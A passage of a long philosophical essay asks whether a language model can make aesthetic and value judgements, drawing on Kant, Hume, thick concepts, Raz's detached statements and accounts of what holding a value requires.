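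| Why is it good for a picture to do that? | It finds a way out of fear without consoling anybody. | To what the picture achieves |
| Why is it better not to console? | It is better to face death as it is. | To something the critic cares about |

The friend can check every answer against the painting except the one in the last row. A friend who wants comfort from art might see everything the critic sees, admire the skill and still reject the verdict. So a critic's reasons can end at what a person sees in the work or at what she thinks is worth having in a work. The second ending is much like the way practical reasons end.

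Page thinks Isenberg's account leaves out the third row. Clark tells readers where to look, but he also shares an understanding of how the painting's theme, figures and shading fit together. Readers have to take up his perspective to know what he means by "balance", and they usually need to see the painting too. Someone who has only read about it can learn that it is balanced, as thousands of paintings are, but can't tell whether the light cancels the dark, compensates for it or exists beside it. Page allows that a lucky or well-informed reader might work it out.

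### Pleasure that asks for agreement

Immanuel Kant held that a judgement of taste must meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* calls subjectivity and universality. It must rest on the judge's own pleasure or displeasure, and it must claim to hold for everyone. A woman who says she likes olives can happily let others dislike them, but if she says a Poussin painting is beautiful, she thinks people who disagree are missing something. She is making what Kant called "a claim to everyone's assent" (quoted in Servaña 2026, *Kantian Ontological Æsthetics*).

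It is odd that a private pleasure should support a claim that others ought to agree. Part of Kant's explanation is that the pleasure is disinterested, meaning that it doesn't come from wanting to do or bring about anything. On his account, judging an act morally good gives us a desire to do it, while judging a painting beautiful requires only that we contemplate it. The pleasure comes from the free and harmonious play of mental powers that he thinks all human beings share. If it doesn't depend on one person's private wants, others ought to be able to feel it too.

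This is the weakest part of the theory, because people could share the same powers and still find that different things set those powers in play. Servaña argues that the claim to universality must ultimately be grounded in God, but that won't persuade anyone who already doubted the claim.

Other people's opinions can't replace one's own pleasure in a work. Kant writes that if a poem bores him, he will stop his ears against the critics' rules and sooner believe the rules false than let them decide. A hundred people praising the poem would not give him grounds for his judgement either, as Robson reports in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim later stated the acquaintance principle, that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects. Its defenders often accept a good reproduction in place of the original.

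Conceptual art removes the need to look at a work, but not the need to respond to it. Marcel Duchamp once exhibited a urinal that, as the critic and philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out, looked just like an ordinary one. Somebody who has read two accurate sentences about it may have grasped as much as a visitor to the gallery, so a system that works only with text has one less disadvantage here. But a response is still needed, as it is with mathematical theorems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes were already counted among the objects of taste by eighteenth-century writers. People don't have to *see* a theorem to find it elegant, but they do have to understand it and respond to it.

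Inference from reliable signs is harder to answer. A listener who has loved eleven of Haydn's twelve London symphonies has good reason to think well of the twelfth before she hears it. Robson's larger case is the test of time. People often come to know that a work is excellent because critics in many different periods have judged it so, which means relying on others' reports. Robson argues that nobody can accept this test and also deny that testimony gives aesthetic knowledge.

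He seems to be right about knowledge. Someone who can't read Greek and has no translation can know that Homer is a great poet. But that person hasn't found Homer great, and Kant was describing what it is to find something beautiful. How far to rely on a critic's word is a separate question.

### Hume's true judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, also starts from feeling, but he gives evidence a larger role. He writes that beauty exists only in the mind that contemplates things, not in the things themselves. Yet he also holds that anyone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as wrong as someone who thinks a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He explains how a feeling can be wrong by appealing to the joint verdict of true judges, who have strong sense, delicate sentiment, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

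Hume explains delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong. Hume thinks general rules of art can vindicate a good critic as the key vindicated the kinsmen. If a bad critic accepts a principle because of its effect on him in other works, and someone shows him that it also applies to the work he is judging, he has to admit he missed something.

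But the key shows only that there was iron and leather in the wine. Both men also said the wine was good, and nothing found in the cask could confirm that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns against reading the essay apart from the rest of Hume's philosophy, and his moral theory makes this gap between the facts and the verdict less surprising. There too, reasoning can establish all the facts about an act, but the verdict comes from feeling.

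Critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle, because he seems to define good works as those that true judges admire, and true judges as those who admire good works. Hume answers that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. This answer works well for most of the marks of a true judge, but less well for comparison, because he wants judges who know "superior beauties", and somebody has to say which those are.

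He can appeal instead to how long a work has lasted, since Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleases them in Paris and London. But that test is biased too. Robson observes that critics have systematically undervalued many works because of the artist's sex, race or class, so he infers nothing from a work's failure to last.

Even faultless judges would sometimes disagree. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks no standard could settle which preference is right.

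The contemporary philosopher Jerrold Levinson thinks the real problem is why anyone else should care what true judges prefer. Suppose there are such judges, and they prefer Beethoven's late quartets to the dance music that a bus driver already enjoys at home. Levinson's answer begins with masterpieces, which, in a phrase that Robson quotes, "singularly stand the test of time". Their lasting appeal is a sign that they can reward people unusually well. Those who appreciate them best are therefore good guides to what else might reward the driver, if he learned to hear what they hear. This gives him a reason to try the quartets, though not to pretend that he likes them. The argument assumes that the judges enjoy music in something like the way he could.

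### A language model as true judge

According to a 2025 proposal, a large language model comes closer to Hume's true judge than any person does, because it has read more, compares faster and has no friends to favour.

The case that a model can meet Hume's standards for a critic is strongest for comparison. Hume thought that only someone used to weighing works from different ages and nations could rank a new one properly, and a model can compare a sonnet with hundreds of others in seconds. It is also less doubtful than it was that a model can have strong sense, another of Hume's standards. Triple Ampersand's *The Work of Art in the Age of Cybernetic Criticism* (2022), an essay about what a machine critic would need, criticized the language model GPT-3 for lacking a child's everyday knowledge of the world. That criticism is out of date, because current models can explain why a lie in chapter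 three of a novel matters in chapter thirty.

It is less clear whether a model has what Hume calls practice. Its training text contains more poems than anybody could read and a great deal of criticism of them. But Hume recommends practice because it makes a person's *feeling* more exact. Training makes a model better at predicting text, which might give it an exact response to poems or only an exact knowledge of what reviewers tend to write.

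A model can be prejudiced even though it has no rivals to envy. If generations of critics undervalued novels by women, a model that learned from those critics may do so too. It may also recognise a famous stanza and repeat the usual praise. However, Hume wants a judge to adopt the point of view of an author's intended audience, and a model may do this better than most people because it was trained on writing from many periods. He also asks for a *joint* verdict, but a thousand copies of one model all learned from the same text, so their agreement adds little to the verdict of one.

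That leaves delicate sentiment, which Hume defines partly as perceiving every ingredient in a composition. A machine might do that without feeling anything, just as a laboratory instrument could have found the iron in Hume's example of the wine. But in the same passage he denies delicacy to anyone in whom such qualities produce no "sensible delight or uneasiness", so by his definition perceiving the ingredients without feeling isn't enough.

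A defender of the proposal can fall back on the more modest claim that a model that has learned from centuries of human admiration might report what true judges would feel about a new poem. Hume compares the standard of beauty to an object's true colour, which is how it looks in daylight to a healthy eye. The model would then be like a colour-blind person who sorts paint with a good instrument. It could have blind spots. Triple Ampersand suggests that a machine with no detailed understanding of the human passage from childhood to death might miss the point of a *memento mori*, a work meant to remind people that they will die. Researchers can measure how closely models agree with human critics.

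This retreat is a large concession, however, because the model is no longer one of the judges whose pleasure sets the standard. Its rankings are only evidence of that standard, and the bus driver has reason to care about them only as evidence of what people like him could come to enjoy.

Kant would say that even a perfect witness makes no judgement of taste. However accurate it was, it would only know how people respond to the poem, as would someone who had counted the hundred voices. For Kant, judging the poem beautiful means taking pleasure in it and expecting others to do the same, so a system that feels no pleasure cannot make that judgement. Ana's brother could rely on her caring about bridges without caring about them himself. If Kant is right, nobody can rely on another person's pleasure in that way, because anyone who judges the poem beautiful must feel the pleasure themselves.

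Isenberg holds that a critic's reason succeeds when somebody follows it and sees what it points out. A model that has never enjoyed anything can still give such reasons. It can tell a visitor to compare the woman on the path with the dark corner, or tell a reader to say a stanza aloud and listen for the missing beat. Page holds that the reader must also take up the critic's perspective, and a model may have none of its own. But it can describe Clark's perspective, or a new and coherent one, and the visitor can try looking at the painting from that perspective.

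## Using a value concept without sharing the value

When a model describes Clark's way of seeing the Poussin, it uses words such as "balance", which describe the picture and praise it at once. In 1985 the English philosopher Bernard Williams called the ideas behind such words thick concepts. "Bad" is thin, because someone who hears that an act was bad learns little except that the speaker is against it. "Selfish" is thick because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, a bad act counts as selfish only if the agent gives herself a certain priority over others. "Cruel", "chaste" and "elegant" are thick too, and it is hard to discuss a life or a poem for long without words like these. If only people who share a value can apply the word for it correctly, a system without values will misapply such words long before it reaches the end of a chain of reasons.

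### Is there a pattern to learn?

Expressivists such as the British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a thick word has two parts, a description and an attitude for or against whatever fits it. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* retells an example that the American philosopher Allan Gibbard invented to show how this would work. An imaginary people, the Kumi, have the word "gopa". They see that somebody has killed an outsider in the face of danger, conclude that the act is gopa, and then glory in it. A visitor who found the killing revolting could still learn the word, because the Kumi classify the act before they glory in it.

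John McDowell argued in 1981 that not all real value words work like this. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) reconstructs his argument as a refutation of expressivism. The part about outsiders is roughly this.

1. If a thick concept splits into a description and an attitude, the description alone settles which cases the concept covers.
2. An outsider who had learned the description could then say which new cases insiders would include, without even trying to make sense of why they care.
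3. For at least some thick concepts, no outsider could do this.
4. So at least some thick concepts do not split in this way.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Two of Croom's examples and one from Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017) support it by showing that the descriptions people propose keep failing.

| Word | A plausible description | A case that fits the description but not the word |
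|---|---|---|
| Courageous | Strength and determination in a conflict | A man in a hospital slaps crying babies so that he can read in peace |
| Delicate | Small, pale and fragile | A scrap of rotting flesh |
| Kind | Concern for others | A torturer attends closely to what his victim feels |

One could repair the first description by adding that the determination must not be foolish or must serve an appropriate end. But "foolish" and "appropriate" are evaluative words, so an outsider who had to do without evaluation couldn't use the repaired description.

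Kirchin gives a longer example about kindness. It may be cruel to keep chocolate from a small child who badly wants it, but kind if her teeth might rot. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to share it after all. It may even be kind to give her more than the other children get, though that is unfair. Further details can keep reversing the verdict. An outsider could list every combination of facts that has counted as kind so far, but couldn't work out from the list how to continue it. Philosophers call such a concept shapeless, meaning that the things it covers have nothing in common that a person could pick out without drawing on the evaluation.

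Sibley had already said something similar about delicacy. McDowell explains that insiders group cases by what matters to them, so someone who can't see what matters will see no pattern in the cases.

The argument proves less than McDowell wanted. Kirchin agrees with its conclusion but thinks that shapelessness doesn't quite establish it. Blomberg calls the argument "remarkably weak" because its third step rests on a thought experiment that people have different intuitions about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* points out that the argument also affects only theories on which some description covers exactly the same cases as the concept. Stephan Burton's theory isn't one of these. He takes "selfish" to mean roughly "bad because of some particular way of putting oneself first". A woman who helps herself when she could have helped two other people just as much may not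 be selfish, but she may be if she could have helped seven. On this theory the concept has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, but the evaluation helps to determine which cases the concept covers.

Burton's theory doesn't make the outsider's task any easier, because he still has to know what insiders would think bad about the case with seven people. So even if McDowell was wrong about how thick concepts are put together, he may have been right that nobody can use them well without understanding their point.

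### Understanding the point without sharing it

Understanding why insiders care about something is a weaker requirement than caring about it oneself. The stronger requirement would support the argument against machines much more, but McDowell didn't claim it. He writes that "there need be no difficulty" about an outsider who doesn't share the community's admiration. He thinks an outsider must fail if they haven't even tried to make sense of that admiration.

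Williams describes an observer living in a community that prizes chastity. She can learn to predict which remarks or clothes its members will call unchaste, even if she privately thinks chastity worthless. But to do this, she has to "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point", for example by seeing what the members are afraid of losing.

Croom holds the stricter view that using "courageous" properly requires having a moral upbringing and sharing the outlook that makes some acts praiseworthy. But his examples don't require that much. A cynic who thinks courage is overrated can see as well as anyone that the man who slaps babies isn't courageous.

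Hare's example of a hard-bitten man also counts against the stronger requirement. This man can recognise the qualities that people call kind, but he doesn't esteem them. When he hears of someone whose qualities are a little different, he predicts that people will esteem her as well and call her kind. Blomberg objects that Hare has assumed that "kind" has a descriptive sense for the man to extend. The objection is fair if the example is meant to prove that kindness has a descriptive shape. But the man predicts whom people will call kind by predicting what they will esteem, so he must understand a good deal about what they value, without valuing any of it himself.

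Blomberg also raises a harder question. If Williams's observer neither shares the value nor has a neutral description that covers the same cases, what does her understanding of the concept consist of? Kirchin answers with the example of an anthropologist who meets a people with the concept "schmaboo". It resembles taboo, except that it lapses after dark, applies only to what physically disabled people do, and carries the death penalty. The anthropologist can learn the concept without accepting any of this. She already thinks some acts are seriously out of bounds and has concepts such as "illicit" and "limit", and she can get from these to schmaboo by imagining and pretending.

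This suggests a requirement between the two, that an observer needn't share the value in question but must hold *some* values from which to imagine other people's. Williams's observer meets it, and the hard-bitten man presumably does too, but a system that holds no values would not. This is quite plausible as an account of how human beings understand strangers, but it doesn't follow that there is no other way. A language model has learned from a great many explanations of what people admire and can't stand, and Kirchin's example doesn't show that this material would be inadequate. Some people also seem able to judge right and wrong without caring about either, though they grew up among people who do care.

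### Inverted commas

In 1958 the philosopher Philippa Foot argued that some evaluations follow directly from facts. She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing disrespect must accept that it is rude, and that calling it rude condemns it. Critics following Hare reply that if Foot is right about "rude", anyone who accepts that a dance is an overt sexual display must also accept that it is lewd, and therefore bad in a way. But plenty of people accept that description of a dance and deny that the dance is bad in any way, without contradicting themselves.

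People who don't share the value behind a word like "lewd" can put the word in inverted commas, on paper or by tone of voice. When they call a dance "lewd", they mean that it is the sort of thing certain other people call lewd. Hare thought "rude" could be used in the same neutral way. Foot had pointed out, however, that a word can still apply to something when a speaker avoids using it. A prune is still a prune even if someone who hates the word insists on calling it a "dried plum".

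A program could use every value word in inverted commas, so that "cruel" meant only "what people call cruel". Most of the time nobody would notice, because what people call cruel and what is cruel are mostly the same. They differ when a whole community misapplies its own word. Suppose everyone at a school thinks of caning as firm, until one teacher says it has been cruel all along. She isn't predicting what her colleagues will say, since they would all disagree with her at that point. Someone who used "cruel" only in inverted commas could predict that the colleagues might come to agree with her, but couldn't join her in saying that they were wrong.

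The philosopher Simon Blackburn has a moral reason for separating a word's description from the attitude it carries. When men call a woman "cute", the word comes with a way of treating her. Blackburn wants to be able to agree that she is what they call cute but deny that this is any reason to treat her that way. He thinks that if description and attitude can't be separated, it becomes too hard to criticise a community that uses such a word.

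Unlike Hare, he doesn't need every thick concept to have a descriptive shape. He accepts that an outsider couldn't master "funny" or "gross", and sees no reason to expect all funny things to have something in common apart from people's reaction. He thinks that to be consistent in ethics, it is enough that we worry when we react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them, even if the things we react to in one way don't form a single kind. He thinks, though, that "cruel" and "courageous" cover a describable range of acts, and notes that words with such a range are easier to teach. If he is right, an outsider should find "cruel" easier to learn than "funny" or, presumably, "elegant".

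The philosopher T. M. Scanlon questions what people gain by mastering a thick concept. Williams had said that the world guides the use of such concepts, so people can *know* that an act was cowardly, and an adviser can help a friend by pointing out that his plan would be a betrayal. In *Thickness and Theory*, Scanlon (2003) replies that if people need an evaluative outlook to apply the concept, the world alone isn't guiding them, and their judgements are only as objective as that outlook. He adds that "content is a virtue only if it is the right content", since racist concepts have plenty of content too.

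Someone can therefore know exactly what counts as chaste and still wonder whether to care. Scanlon thinks a general account of right and wrong can answer that question for "promise" and "lie". People need to rely on one another, and principles that nobody could reasonably reject explain why a promise binds and when it stops binding. But chastity and some kinds of honour are ideals that don't derive from what people owe to one another. Whether they are worth valuing is a further question, which even perfect accuracy with the word "chaste" would not help anyone answer. Scanlon holds that any answer will itself rest on a judgement of value, a claim he calls the "no escape thesis".

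### What successful prediction would show

Suppose a language model classifies descriptions of new acts as cruel or not cruel as reliably as insiders agree with one another. Its success wouldn't show that "cruel" has a descriptive shape that the network has detected. The model has more evidence than McDowell's outsider, who has only neutral facts. It learned from text in which people condemn, excuse and admire one another's acts and argue about why, which is evidence about the point of the word. Williams would expect roughly this success from an observer who had read a great deal.

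A cleaner experiment would train a system only on neutral descriptions, each labeled with whether insiders call the act cruel. The descriptions would be hard to prepare. Kirchin argues that many words are neither clearly evaluative nor clearly neutral, and suggests that even "similar" and "relevant" may be evaluative. If researchers removed every doubtful word, they might keep little more than words like "table" and "left".

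If they managed it and the system did well on new cases, McDowell's third step would look false, since an outsider would have done what he thought no outsider could do. The concept might still be shapeless. According to Blomberg, Jonathan Dancy argued in 1998 that a neural network could in principle learn a shapeless concept. Such a network must respond to something in its input. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines shapelessness as the lack of any non-evaluative similarity that is intelligible on its own, and a few billion parameter values aren't a similarity anybody could understand.

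Successful prediction would bear more clearly on whether one must share a value to apply the word for it. If the system doesn't hold the value, then correct use doesn't require holding it. If the system does hold it, then the system has at least one value. Either way, the argument that machines can't apply value words because they have no values fails.

This assumes a demanding test. Most acts that people call cruel resemble earlier ones, so a program could classify them correctly by recognizing familiar wording. Pairs like Kirchin's chocolate cases make a better test, because one added detail ought to reverse the answer. Even a perfect score wouldn't show what happens inside the network when it answers, but researchers can study that directly.

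### Advice from another point of view

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described how a speaker can use a value word without sharing the value or putting the word in inverted commas. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes his example of a man who takes a vegetarian friend to a dinner party and says, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." The speaker isn't a vegetarian and doesn't think the meat is a reason to leave the dish. He is saying what his friend ought to do from a vegetarian's point of view, and the friend knows it. Raz calls this a detached statement. Similarly, a Catholic who is an expert in rabbinical law can tell an Orthodox Jew what he should do, and a lawyer can tell a client what tax she ought to pay without having an opinion on whether it is just.

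McBride asks what the speaker at the dinner party has actually said. Write O for "you ought to make it true that", V for "you intend to live as a vegetarian" and E for "you eat this dish". There are two candidates:

V → O(not E)

O(V → not E)

According to the first reading, anyone who intends to live as a vegetarian ought not to eat the dish. This makes it far too easy to create duties, because by the same reasoning anyone who intends to be a serial killer ought to murder several people. According to the second reading, the friend only ought not to both intend to live as a vegetarian and eat the dish. He can comply equally well by leaving the dish or by giving up vegetarianism. The would-be killer should give up his intention, because a separate norm forbids murder. McBride prefers the second reading. He leaves open whether detached statements give people reasons at all, since it is notoriously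 hard to say why anyone should be coherent.

A speaker who makes a detached statement can end a chain of reasons with a value that he need not share. If Raz's friend asks why he shouldn't eat the dish, the speaker can say that it contains meat. If the friend asks why that matters, the speaker can remind him that he thinks it wrong to kill animals for food. A model could advise the engineer in the same way. But Raz's friend knows whose values the speaker has in mind, while a person who gets the same sentence from a model may well take it for the model's own opinion or a plain fact.

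In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały in effect asked seven models for detached statements from two rival points of view. The political philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. Robert Nozick held that any amount of inequality can be just if people acquired and transferred what they own without violating anyone's rights. The researchers wanted a case that the models couldn't have read about, so they invented a world of sentient shapes. Shapes with fewer angles get onto the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. The researchers asked the models what would make this world just according to each philosopher, and marked the answers as they would students' essays.

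Five of the seven models were marked as applying Rawls's theory properly, and four as applying Nozick's. The best answers came from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that works through a problem before answering. Applying Rawls's theory, it raised the possibility of letting triangles keep their advantage as long as the council's policies helped pentagons and hexagons. Applying Nozick's, it answered that the arrangement was just if the shapes had acquired their angles justly and nobody had violated their rights. Another model, Gemma-2-27B, summarised Nozick's theory poorly but still applied it correctly, so it probably wasn't repeating a memorised summary. A smaller model attributed Rawls's principle to Nozick.

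QwQ-32B reasoned well from both theories, and nobody could consistently hold both, so its success with at least one of them can't have depended on sharing it. The study was small, with one question about each philosopher, and the researchers graded the answers against their own understanding of the theories. The models date from late 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so their failures are weak evidence of what models can do now. The more important limit is that Rawls and Nozick wrote their principles down, so applying them is more like advising on rabbinical law than like learning what a community finds cruel.

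### Where borrowed values run out

Suppose the vegetarian's grandmother cooked the dish, and he also thinks a grandson should eat what his grandmother makes for him. He ought to leave the dish as a vegetarian and eat it as a grandson. On McBride's reading, he can meet both requirements only by giving up one of his two intentions, and neither requirement determines which. If he has already decided that grandmothers come first, an adviser can use that ranking too without sharing it. But if he hasn't decided, anyone who tells him to eat the dish is ranking the two values for him.

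A person's values may also not settle the question. The vegetarian may never have thought about oysters, so an adviser has to extend the vegetarian's value to a new case. If the value is shapeless, that requires understanding its point, and a perceptive adviser might do this better than the vegetarian. But there may be no answer to find. If the engineer has never decided how much her evenings at home counted, her answer could depend on her mood or on how the question was worded. A model that confidently told her the career was worth it by her own standards might be giving her a standard when it was supposed to report hers.

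Borrowing is least useful when the value is itself in question. If the friend asks whether he should go on being a vegetarian, it doesn't help to tell him that from a vegetarian's point of view he should. The engineer's question raises the same problem if she is asking whether bridges *deserved* to matter to her so much. An adviser can still reason from something else the person cares about. The friend may be sure that causing needless pain is wrong even while he doubts everything else about his diet. This often works, because people seldom doubt all their values at once, and Scanlon quotes Williams's similar recommendation that critics of a practice use whatever ethical material still commands some loyalty. But somebody has to decide which of the friend's convictions should count against the others, and by the no escape thesis that decision is a value judgement too. If he then asks what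 the adviser thinks, he wants the adviser's own judgement, which a detached statement doesn't give.

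## What it takes to hold a value

When the vegetarian asks what his adviser thinks, he assumes that the adviser has values to judge by. Holding a value requires at least caring about something as worth having or doing, letting it guide one's choices, and staying committed to it. Philosophers disagree about what caring involves, and whether a machine could care depends on which of them is right.

Suppose a woman has grown old roses behind her house for thirty years. She gets up at five to cover them when there is a frost, and she once turned down a better flat because it had no garden. We can compare her with a thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C, and with a chess engine, a program that searches through possible moves and plays the one with the highest score. The gardener passes all six tests in the table.

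| What valuing might require | A test | Thermostat | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable dispositions to choose | Does it go on choosing the same kind of thing when circumstances change? | Yes, though it has only one choice to make | Yes |
| Endorsement of one's own desires | Can it side with or against what it wants? | No | No |
| Emotional vulnerability | Does it grieve or rejoice as the thing does badly or well? | No | No |
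| Sentience | Can it feel pleasure or pain? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| A life of its own | Can things go well or badly for it? | No | No |
| Interpretability | Do beliefs and desires explain its behaviour better than anything simpler? | No | Yes |

The engine passes only the tests for stable choices and interpretability, which depend on behaviour alone. The cases of an addict, a zombie and a bacterium show how the other four requirements differ.

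### Reliable choices

On the least demanding account, valuing something is just being disposed to choose it. The gardener's family could test her by offering a cheap holiday in the week of the frosts, or plastic roses that never need covering. The chess engine does well on such tests because it plays to win from any legal position, including ones nobody has reached before. But a smoker who wishes he had never started also chooses cigarettes very regularly, and it would be odd to say that he values smoking.

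Engineers who try to give AI systems human values mostly assume an account of this kind. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject, which they found by following citations of four influential ones. They report that 79% of the papers don't define values and 82% use preferences in their place. In a typical experiment, raters see two replies from a model and pick the better one. About 90% of the papers treat values as measurable, and 87% rely on maximising utility, the quantity used to rank Ana's and Ben's jobs. The figure for missing definitions is somewhat uncertain, since reviewers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, compared with about 85% on whether it relied on preferences.

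A rater who picks the gentler of two replies may value kindness, or may have been in a hurry and picked it because it was shorter. The papers mostly discuss human values, but their assumption that a stable preference is enough for holding a value would also apply to machines. Training a model to prefer gentle replies would then give it a value, and the claim that it values nothing would be false, though few people who make that claim would be persuaded.

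### Taking sides with a desire

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained what the smoker lacks. People want things, but they also want to have some desires and not others. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and wants to be rid of the craving, so he takes the drug out of a desire he doesn't side with. Frankfurt called a creature that never sides with one of its desires over another a wanton. The gardener may hate getting up at five, but she is glad to be someone who does it.

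A chess engine can score positions, but it can't evaluate the function it uses to score them. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) makes a similar complaint about algorithms in general. She describes programs that find customers for expensive and nearly worthless colleges by looking in the poorest postcodes for people who have clicked on ads for payday loans. The programs can't question whether it is right to prey on such people, and they can't look for more ethical work. She adds that people can reprogram an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. That was a fair description of most software in 2021, but it is less obviously true of a language model, which often changes its answer when a user gives it an argument.

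Endorsement also has a problem as an account of what people value. The philosopher Gary Watson asked why the addict's wish to be free of his craving should show what he values, when it is only another desire. If he has to endorse that wish as well, this starts a regress much like the regress of justification. Frankfurt later answered that the regress stops when a person is wholehearted, meaning that he is no longer conflicted about which desires to side with.

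Endorsement may not be necessary either. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong to do so, and many readers think he values Jim's freedom more than the rules he would defend if asked. A dog presumably has no opinion about its devotion to its owner, but it seems harsh to conclude that the dog values nothing.

### Minding when things go wrong

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler includes emotion in his account of valuing. On his account, someone who values a thing believes that it is valuable, treats facts about it as reasons for acting, is open to a range of emotions about it, and regards those emotions as deserved. If a digger flattened the roses, the gardener would grieve and think her grief was the right response. Her brother-in-law, who agrees that old roses are precious, might just note the loss, because he believes they are valuable without valuing them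 himself. The dog's misery when its owner leaves is some evidence of valuing on this account, though the dog can hardly have a view about whether its misery is deserved.

When a chess engine loses its queen, its score for the position might fall from +2 to −7, and it looks for different moves. Someone who thinks an emotion is basically a shift in priorities could call this a very minimal form of dismay. Véliz would not, because she thinks valuing requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She borrows the zombie from philosophy of mind, an imaginary being that behaves just as a person does but has no experience. A moral zombie would give to charity and cry at sad films but feel nothing. Suppose the zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because her foot hurts. It moves, but Véliz doubts that a being that has never felt pain can be responding to the reason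 the woman gave. She concludes that a machine's values could at most be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

She doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour if they know what pain is like.

Véliz quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who writes that for a being without emotional investment "all options are on an equal footing". That is true of Cleo, who gave every outcome a utility of 5. But a system can rank options without feeling anything, as a chess engine does when it rates one move out of forty far above the rest. Véliz therefore has to say that ranking isn't caring, and she relies mainly on what readers think about the zombie to support this. A functionalist, who holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, will think that the zombie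 cares, since it does everything a caring person does.

Véliz's first reply to the functionalist is that a machine that follows instructions will only track stand-ins for morality. A rule against making people cry would stop it from vaccinating children. A programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but there will be other cases that nobody thought of. This is convincing about handwritten rules, but a neural network doesn't have to work from such rules. Her second reply is that treating machines as moral agents would let their makers escape blame. That may be an excellent reason not to blame machines, but it leaves open whether a machine could value anything.

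### Having something to lose

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought readers need a life of their own to care about in order to follow an ordinary story, so he expected machines to have great difficulty with language. Current language models have proved that expectation wrong, but they may still not care about anything.

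Heylighen traces caring back to the need of living things to keep rebuilding themselves. Animals that detected poison only after swallowing it left few descendants. Others evolved a sense of taste that makes them spit out a bitter berry before it can kill them, and Heylighen regards human feelings and ideals as later, more abstract additions to the same system. Even a bacterium changes direction when the food around it gets scarcer, whereas a river does nothing to preserve itself in a drought, nor does a thermostat when its battery runs down.

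The bacterium can do well or badly, but it surely doesn't grieve or take sides among its desires. It would be a stretch to say that it holds values as the gardener does, so having something to lose can't be enough for holding values. It may not be necessary either. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, which looks a lot like self-preservation. Heylighen can answer that the cleaner doesn't make its own parts, but it is hard to see why that should affect whether it cares about anything. People also value things that do nothing for their survival, such as old roses, and some people die for what they value.

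Heylighen has a better argument, based on feeling. He thinks that to feel is to experience a situation as good or bad for oneself. If so, a system with nothing to lose cannot feel, and if Véliz is also right that valuing requires feeling, it cannot value anything. The argument depends on both claims, and both are open to dispute.

### Making sense of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett cared much less about what goes on inside a system than about whether people can best explain and predict what it does by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this approach interpretationism. They quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Nobody can predict a strong chess engine's moves by doing its arithmetic by hand,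 but anyone who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will take a queen its opponent has carelessly left undefended. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, by contrast, adds nothing to saying that it switches on below 20°C.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to this way of finding a mind in a program. If slightly different wording makes a program behave very differently, no single goal explains what it does. Nobody could get the gardener to dig up her roses by rephrasing the request. They also see problems with goals that come entirely from a user's instructions, and with programs that remember nothing from one session to the next. One of their replies is that each session might contain a separate agent with its own short-lived desires. They leave it open whether language models pass this test.

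Even a clear pass would show only that the system has a desire. The gardener wants a biscuit at eleven, but she wouldn't defend biscuits against criticism or turn down a flat for them. An interpretationist could say that a value is a desire that someone also argues for, makes sacrifices for and regrets failing to act on, all of which show in behaviour. Someone who thinks valuing has to be felt will object that a zombie could do all this without feeling anything.

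Perhaps people haven't agreed on one test for holding a value because they ask what somebody values for different purposes. An estate agent needs to know whether the gardener will choose to sell, while a neighbour deciding whether to write to her after the accident with the digger needs to know how she will feel.

### Judging without caring

Even if no machine cares about anything, machines may still be able to make value judgements, unless judging requires caring. Motivational internalism is the view that it does, because sincerely judging something good or right brings at least some motivation. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation*, strong internalists think this connection is necessary, so someone who judges that she ought to tell the truth must have some motivation to tell it, even if she lies out of self-interest.

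This fits much of ordinary experience. If a man said that eating meat was terribly wrong and then ate a steak without reluctance, his friends would doubt that he meant it. The philosopher Michael Smith pointed out that motives also tend to follow changes of mind, so a voter who becomes convinced that she should support the other party is usually then inclined to vote for it. Externalists, who deny the necessary connection, explain this by saying most people want to do what is right. They also think there could be an amoralist, someone who makes the same moral judgements as everyone else but doesn't care.

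Internalism is most plausible for judgements about what one should do oneself. A friend who judges that the engineer's career was worth it has no action to take, since the career is over and wasn't his. An internalist might require a feeling instead, such as being glad for her, but a biographer who had never liked her could reach the same judgement without that feeling. So even if internalism is true of moral decisions, it may not apply to many of the questions people ask machines.

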